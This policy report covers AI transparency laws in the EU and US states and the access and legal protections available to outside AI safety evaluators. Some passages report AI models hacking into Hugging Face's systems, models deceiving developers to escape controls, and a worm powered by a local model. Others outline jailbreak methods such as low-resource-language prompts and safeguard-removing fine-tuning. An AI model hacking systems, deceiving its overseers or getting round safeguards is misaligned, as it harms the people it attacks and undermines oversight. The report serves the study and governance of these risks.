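A nonprofit that cannot get early access to a model has to start from what the company publishes about it. Disclosure laws make companies publish more, but they can also require a nonprofit to write similar documents about its own model. For small groups, this paperwork is mainly a concern under European law, because hardly any of them could reach the American compute threshold.

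### What a small provider has to write

Article 53 of the AI Act (as amended, reproduced by Eduverse) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The technical documentation, the longest of these, describes how the provider trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. An annex to the Act sets the minimum content, which includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the training compute and the energy used. The provider must keep the document up to date but has to hand it over only if the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks. A careful laboratory will already have most of this information in its paper and training logs. The energy figure is the most likely to be missing,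 since a university that borrows time on a national supercomputer may never receive a measurement, but the annex lets it estimate the figure from the compute it used.

The provider has to explain the model's abilities and limits to other companies well enough for them to meet their own duties, but it can leave out trade secrets.

If the nonprofit releases its 32-billion-parameter model under an open licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. EU copyright law generally lets people copy lawfully accessible web pages for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. The policy must set out how the provider will find and respect these reservations. Universities and nonprofit research organisations have a separate right to mine text for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. It is doubtful how far that right helps once a group has placed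 the resulting model on the market, so respecting reservations from the start is safer. The Swiss universities behind Apertus did this, and also left out pages whose owners opted out after the pages were first collected.

For the training summary, the provider fills in a European Commission template, naming the main datasets and listing the web domains that supplied the most material. Most providers must list the top 10% of domains, but small firms can stop at the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

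The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also helps by providing a form for the technical documentation, allowing simpler methods for smaller firms, and letting those with a systemic-risk model ask the AI Office for support with evaluations. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate. For a small team, filling in the form is probably less work than designing and defending an alternative. However, signatories must keep their documentation for ten years after release, which is difficult for research groups because few grants last that long.

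A university or nonprofit counts as a small firm if it meets the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise that the EU has used since 2003, which requires fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Any body engaged in economic activity can be an enterprise, whatever its legal form. A nonprofit institute with 60 staff could therefore qualify, and the commercial activity that made it a provider would support its claim. A large university would not qualify, because it has too many staff. An organisation is also usually excluded if public bodies control a quarter or more of it, so even a small state-run institute may have to complete the full version of the disclosure.

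The cost depends heavily on whether the group kept good records during training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper that proposes fuller reporting on models companies use in-house, leaves staff time and other costs to future research. A rough calculation suggests the burden would be proportionally heavier for smaller training runs. If the copyright policy and training summary take one person two months at $10,000 a month, the $20,000 cost would add about 1% to the $1.6 million rental cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model, but about 14% to the $140,000 cost of a run that only just reaches 10^23 FLOP.

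Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce risks at EU level. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A safety group might do the evaluation better than many companies. The other duties would be hard for a university consortium that trained its model on a national supercomputer, because the consortium does not control the machine's security. If it published the weights, it also could not see how people used their copies, and would hear about most incidents from others.

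A small nonprofit that trained a frontier model would have much less to write under the American state laws. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires its transparency report to include only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. This fits on one page, and hardly any of it concerns safety. The nonprofit would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the nonprofit would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

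### What outsiders can read

Large frontier developers must publish considerably more. California requires them to describe how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their models internally. Their transparency reports must also summarise each model's catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

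New York's law, as published by the State Senate, uses nearly the same list but, unlike California's, requires a developer to describe these matters "in detail". In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework does not start until January 2028, according to Levi and colleagues. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

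The table separates the documents that researchers can read from those that go to officials or business partners.

| Document | Who must prepare it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Provider of a general-purpose model | Everyone |
| EU technical documentation | Same, unless the open-source relief applies | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU information for companies building on the model | Same, unless the open-source relief applies | Those companies |
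| EU serious-incident report | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| State safety framework | Large frontier developer | Everyone, with redactions |
| State transparency report | Frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Everyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California and New York) | Large frontier developer, usually every three months | State officials |
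| State critical-incident report | Frontier developer | State officials |
| Illinois audit report | Independent auditor of a large frontier developer | Everyone, with redactions |

Much of the information safety researchers most want is confidential. The summaries on internal use, for example, may be the only official record of risks from models that a company has not released. California and New York exempt these summaries and incident reports from their public-records laws, so a university cannot obtain them by filing a request. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange such reports. This would help officials in other states, but the reports would stay confidential.

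Researchers will get yearly reports of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which California's Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 and New York's new AI office from January 2028. It will be difficult to give useful detail while keeping companies anonymous, because so few train frontier models that a description of a fault could easily identify the one responsible. Both states also let the public report critical incidents, so a laboratory that discovers one can notify the state directly. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

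The EU training summary has a narrower use in helping researchers check whether a model did well on a test because its training data included the answers. The summary's list of the largest sources can show whether they include the site that hosts the test. But it only identifies whole websites and datasets, so it cannot show whether the training data included a particular page. EleutherAI's Pythia project went much further by letting others reconstruct exactly what data each model was trained on and in what order.

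### Grounds for redaction

California and New York let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These conditions improve on what companies had promised voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company could redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". OpenAI did not have to mark what it had left out. Under the state laws, a reader should at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask for the original.

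Some grounds for redacting safety reports are plainly legitimate. A company that tested whether its model could help make a pathogen should not publish the successful prompts. "Trade secrets" is a broader category, and a company could use it to withhold the number of attempts per question or the tools it gave the model, which another laboratory would need to repeat the test. Outsiders have no procedure for challenging a redaction, because only the state can enforce the law.

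### California's law in its first year

SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so there is still little evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's October report considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The November report for the Carnegie Endowment, by Singer, Ziosi and others, also supports the law but says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. It recommends that the state strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to deal with some of these questions.

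Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the index and campaigns on AI risk, found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

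The most detailed evidence concerns changes to the frameworks. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined whether readers could tell from a company's own account what had changed. Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers, matched 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and compared the changes with the changelog or announcement that came with each revision.

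Companies had published an account of what changed for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the accounts did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment is counted as enough. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

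The California law had no visible effect on this. The stricter rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards. One of the later five came from Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover, but the rate is still 67% without it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and companies may become more careful once the state starts to enforce it.

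Some changes matter directly to small research groups. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version contained only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog did not list the change. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research had included doubling the pace as an example, but the revised threshold had no number.

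xAI published no account at all of a revision between December 2025 and June 2026 that contained 44 material changes. This does not prove a violation, because a company may treat a different document as its legal framework. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a separate compliance framework alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Its changelog describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot check the description.

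A serious caveat to Zhu's figures is that all the coders except the author were language models, and a second group of models agreed only moderately with the author on how clearly a company had announced a change. Agreement was much higher on whether a commitment had changed and how, so the finding that most changes loosen commitments is more reliable than the exact figure of 64%.

Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy showing each edit, would provide most of this information, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. Until the law requires such a list, laboratories that study frameworks should save their own dated copies. Companies replaced nine of the files in Zhu's collection without changing the version number, and two of those replacements changed a commitment.

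### Reading a result and checking it

Suppose a company states in its transparency report that its new model cannot give substantial help with a biological weapon. To check this by repeating the test, a university team would need the questions, the scoring method, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the exact version tested. California requires only summaries of the assessment and its results. Even with all the details, the team would usually have access only to the public version of the model, whose safeguards block the dangerous questions, while the company may have tested a version without those safeguards.

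The team can check whether the report fits the framework. If the company promised a test by outside experts in its framework and the report mentions none, the company has either broken its promise or left the test out of the report. The team can make this comparison without access to the model, but only if the promise is specific. For example, a promise that refers to "substantially accelerating" research is harder to check against a report than one that refers to doubling its pace.

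Outsiders can also compare companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set out what twelve developers had promised on evaluations, security and accountability. Zhu's study needed only public documents and some use of commercial models, which shows that small groups can do this kind of work cheaply. Both projects study what companies promise. These documents are much less useful than the weights or a good API account to a researcher studying why models deceive people or whether a safeguard works.

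California's published frameworks therefore mostly give outsiders the developer's account and some means of catching contradictions in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that a company could understate the risks of its internal models when nobody outside can check. But it considers the incentive to mislead weak, because the published framework and confidential reports form a written record that regulators can use against the company. That record gives a company good reason to avoid plain falsehoods but less reason to avoid weak tests, since it can honestly report that it found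 no danger after a poor search.

Illinois comes closest to independent verification with its yearly audits, which start in 2028. A large developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must explain each significant failure to comply and recommend improvements. A July 2025 version of California's bill also included yearly audits, starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not.

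The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so an established nonprofit evaluator might qualify. However, the audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company carried out the biological test it had promised without judging whether the test was any good. A university team could then more safely assume that the test took place, but it would still need access to the model to check the result.

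### Incidents that nobody had to report

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given how the law defines a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the bar is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

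The public heard about this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had attacked and the AI companies themselves. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the nonprofit research group GovAI, concludes that existing rules have important gaps. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

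Extending disclosure duties to near misses would help researchers more than extending them to more disasters, because near misses are more common and show how controls fail before anyone is hurt. But the reports would help small groups only if officials published enough detail about each near miss to study it. Under the present confidentiality rules, a university might see only a few anonymous totals, even if every near miss were reported.

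Many future incidents may not involve a frontier developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. Such a system would probably rely on university researchers for much of its evidence. It could also burden them if it placed duties on anyone who released a small model, so a voluntary channel would suit academic groups better than the duties companies face.

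### Whether disclosure makes companies more guarded

Disclosure duties might lead companies to share less with outside researchers. If an evaluator finds a serious fault, the company may have to report it within 72 hours, so its lawyers may prefer fewer tests, stricter confidentiality or no evaluator at all. Describing an outside test in a transparency report also invites questions about the results, which gives companies another reason to be cautious.

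The state laws address part of this worry. California and New York do not count deception as a critical incident when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Companies risk the main penalties if they fail to report, make misleading statements or break their own frameworks, but not merely because a tester found something alarming. Transparency reports may even encourage companies to cooperate with outside evaluators, because a company that used none has to disclose that.

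The penalty for breaking one's own framework is a bigger problem. A company that promises outside researchers four weeks with every new model risks a fine if it gives them three. It can avoid that risk by saying only that it may invite them, so careful lawyers will prefer vague promises. There is little sign so far that the law has made commitments vaguer. OpenAI loosened its commitment on external access in 2025, before California passed SB 53, and in Zhu's data the share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. But those numbers cover only the written frameworks, and a company can become less willing to work with outsiders without changing its written policy.

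Regulators could counter the incentive by specifying what companies have to disclose. New York's AI office can do this by requiring additional reports, including information about what happened after an incident, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. GovAI also proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, which would make an evaluator's bad news less damaging to the company. These would protect the company that files the report, but the researcher who found the fault would need separate protection.

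## Access rights and legal protection for outside evaluators

An exemption from an AI law relieves a research group of the duties the law places on developers. It doesn't give the group a right to use anyone's model, stop a company from suing or banning it for testing one, or pay for computing. A group that studies closed models has few of those duties anyway, so it usually needs access, legal protection, and computing funds more than an exemption.

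### Who can demand access to a model

The EU's AI Act gives its strongest right of access to the European Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents do not show whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

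The Commission can appoint independent experts, including academics, to carry out the evaluation. They need relevant expertise and must be independent of every AI provider, which could exclude a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants. Appointed experts work on the Commission's question and are bound by the Act's confidentiality rules. Article 92 doesn't help researchers with a different question, though they can try to persuade the AI Office or a member of the panel that a model deserves a closer look.

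The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to helping outside evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including those with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants.

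The Code also bars signatories from taking legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or publications if the evaluators act in good faith. This means, among other things, that they don't misuse personal data, deliberately disrupt the service or endanger the public. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These are good terms for evaluators whom the company has accepted, but a doctoral student who tests the same model uninvited through an ordinary account cannot clearly rely on them. A rejected applicant has no right under the Code to sue for access.

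The EU has gone further for social media. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can order an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to "vetted researchers". Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The regulator decides who qualifies, and the platform can ask for changes to a request only on limited grounds, such as protecting trade secrets.

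Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher studying how a platform's recommendations affect teenagers can apply to a public authority for data, but one studying whether a chatbot deceives its users has to ask the company. The Act might help with an AI feature inside a designated search engine. However, it provides data about a service, and safety researchers often need to run new experiments on the model itself.

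No AI law in the EU or the United States gives an ordinary academic the right to use a model. California and New York require large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. Illinois will require an auditor, but the company chooses which one. A company can therefore close a research group's account for almost any reason, and an export order like the one issued in June 2026 can force it to.

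### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Companies' terms of service forbid much of what red teams do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the problem, reviewed the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The terms typically banned attempts to get around a model's safeguards or to produce hateful or abusive content. The companies meant to deter criminals, but they made no clear exception for researchers testing whether the safeguards work.

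OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have all reportedly suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen without warning or explanation while he was testing whether its model reproduced copyrighted images, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Of the seven companies reviewed, only three had a visible appeals process, and only two gave users some justification for enforcement actions.

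Losing an account over one test can also end a researcher's unrelated projects. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what happens to others, choose milder attacks than they would like, or share results only with close contacts. Many also prefer to study open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, because they can run these on their own machines without risking a ban for a hostile prompt.

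This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. The accounts of researchers' behaviour come from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues, most of the suspended researchers are anonymous, and the sample did not include people whom the rules had deterred altogether. The team also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. A great deal of academic red teaming is published despite the risk of suspension. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that laboratories with direct connections to the companies do much of this work, while less well-connected researchers may not want to take the risk.

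### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two safe harbours to researchers who act in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue them and waives the terms of service that would forbid their work. Under the technical one, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, to offer an appeal, and to restore accounts it closed by mistake.

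In return, researchers would have to follow rules adapted from computer security. They would test only the systems the policy covers, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Legal protection would depend on how researchers behaved, not on whether the company had approved them beforehand. Under the proposal, the company would also not have the final say on who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" over that question in 2024, so either company could withdraw its promise of protection if it disliked a researcher's results.

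Companies might fear that criminals would call themselves researchers. This is a weak objection to protection from lawsuits, because a court can look at what someone did, and a fraudster who never reported a flaw would fail a test of good faith. It is a stronger objection to the technical promise not to block researchers' accounts, because an automated filter has only seconds to block or allow an account that asks about nerve agents, long before anyone can judge good faith. Longpre and colleagues accept this difficulty and suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts in advance, or reviewing suspensions quickly afterwards. Authorisation by a university would probably work well for its own staff, but independent researchers would still need somebody's approval.

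OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the proposal, notes that Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing of its API but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. According to Klyman and colleagues, several other companies indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them.

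In February 2025 some of the same researchers repeated the case for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That finding came from the original review of seven companies, so it adds little new evidence. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published the following month by a larger group led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about safety as well as security, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. The shared system would help because an attack on one model often works on others, as the strings of characters from Carnegie Mellon did in 2023, and reporting the flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed.

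### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful output, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request.

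The Librarian refused in October 2024, for reasons that largely favoured the researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose allies in the Hacking Policy Council had taken part in the proceeding, the Copyright Office concluded that three common techniques do not in themselves violate section 1201:

- using prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a suspension
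- bypassing limits on how quickly a user can send requests

The Office saw no need to exempt conduct that the section didn't prohibit. It also reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

A company that threatens to sue under section 1201 over a hostile prompt has a weak case. But an interpretation of the law protects people less reliably than an exemption, since a court could disagree with it. Breaking encryption to study a model's biases probably remains illegal, because the existing exemption covers only security research. Researchers can petition again for an exemption in the next round, due in 2027.

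### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue over some violations. A researcher with a valid account is authorised to use the model, so the question is whether a forbidden prompt exceeds that authorisation.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made it harder to claim that a researcher who breaks an AI provider's terms of use violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by looking up a license plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends a forbidden prompt through a valid account has misused permitted access but has not entered a part of the computer that was off limits. The Court left open whether a contract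 or policy can by itself put part of a computer off limits, so researchers still face some legal risk.

The risk is much greater after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a new account after a similar letter might be safe under section 1201 and still be liable under the CFAA. Klyman and colleagues warned before the copyright ruling that a section 1201 exemption would not be enough for this reason.

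Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy binds federal prosecutors but not companies, and it is written for research on security flaws. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data has found a security flaw, but it's much less clear that one who shows the chatbot gives women worse medical advice has also found one.

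A user who breaks terms they agreed to can be sued for breach of contract even if no hacking law applies, though a company would struggle to prove much financial loss from a few thousand prompts. The proposed waiver of restrictive terms would remove this risk, but no company can waive criminal liability for producing illegal material, which depends on national law.

### Protection in late 2026

HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise, among other things, not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne had earlier pressed the Justice Department to clarify how the department's 2022 policy applies to AI,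 and turned to industry when it did not get that guidance.

The framework covers safety research and unexpected behaviour, which security policies usually leave out, but it protects nobody until a developer adopts it. CyberScoop named no adopters, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer its questions. Researchers should therefore check that a developer displays the banner before relying on the framework.

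The leading companies have instead kept their own programmes. OpenAI selects outside red teamers by application and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. It takes separate applications for research on safety and misuse. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, researchers may do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and they must not reveal it without notifying the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. That is better than a ban on publication, but the policy is written for vulnerabilities in information systems and is poorly suited to a study of how often a model lies.

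### The means to run a model

Researchers with permission to test an open-weight model still need the chips to run it. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fills 140 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two, which many laboratories have. The largest open models now have around a trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, such a model needs 13 H100s, or in practice two eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour, the two servers cost about $5,400 a week. A funded project can pay this, but most of the academics in Khandelwal's survey had only a handful of chips of their own.

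California's SB 53 includes a plan for public computing called CalCompute. The plan is still preliminary, as the bill analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows. If the legislature provides the money, a 14-member consortium is to design a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and the state must report the design to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Four of the members are to represent universities, other academic research institutions and national laboratories. The law does not specify how many chips the cluster should have or reserve any for safety research. Building it would take more money and time after the report, so laboratories cannot count on CalCompute for their next projects.

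Researchers elsewhere have more computing available to them. Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025, with more than 5,000 advanced chips, and allocates time on it to British researchers. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, takes applications from European researchers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, through which companies and public agencies contribute computing. New York's Empire AI serves its own members. These schemes typically award time by competition and for fixed periods, which suits planned experiments better than urgent checks of newly released models.

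Researchers cannot run a closed model on public computing resources, because the company keeps the weights. The equivalent subsidy for closed models is free API credit, which some companies give to researchers they accept and can later withdraw.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two companies began letting selected outsiders work on their premises, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine through an API.

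Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

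The first results show why the right to disclose redactions matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on hidden evidence, so readers know which findings rest on METR's word.

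*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that, under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. That review was based on a single internal report, while the November assessment drew on far more sensitive material. With only one example of each, it is too early to say that deeper access leads to less detailed publications, but the companies' incentives favor that outcome.

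OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, who each have a defined task and work under different terms: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice; six staff for four months | Two reports; redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
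| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redaction of confidential information; possible delay |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults; six weeks | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training through models' internal workings | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers; some findings to be published |

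The arrangements allow for delays as well as redactions. OpenAI's protocol provides for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had already reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is normal in computer security and protects users, but it becomes a problem if it has no end date or the company can extend it on its own.

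Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

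OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow tasks and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

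The criticism is fair if the pilot is compared with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it. The rule on employees could do more damage than the missing Slack account, because evaluators often learn about a problem from a conversation before they find it in the data. Apollo has some protection because it is allowed to say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

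### Can selected access replace general access?

Companies have good reasons to limit the deepest access to a few evaluators. An evaluator that can read training data and unreleased models is a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The work is also expensive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. A four-person nonprofit could not do this even if invited. Academics with API accounts, however many there were, could not answer the question METR is studying at OpenAI, because the public never sees how the model behaves during training.

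One objection to relying on a few evaluators is that the companies choose them. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped with its access programmes. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Goodfire's position is especially awkward because its work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers and, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. One remedy is to have someone else choose the evaluators. A September 2026 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and assign them to audits. Anthropic has promised its own proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December.

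Having an independent evaluator does not make hidden evidence public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for auditors to check companies against settled standards, and that nobody can develop those standards from private judgements. This argument is strong because much of the evidence in the field has several plausible interpretations, as METR admits of its own assessment, and other scientists could help choose between them if they saw the evidence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

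General access also lets researchers find problems that small teams do not think to look for. Two academic projects did so without needing to work inside OpenAI. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages that models have little training data for, such as Zulu, and found that GPT-4 often answered ones it would have refused in English. Other academics discovered that customers could remove a model's safeguards through a company's fine-tuning service.

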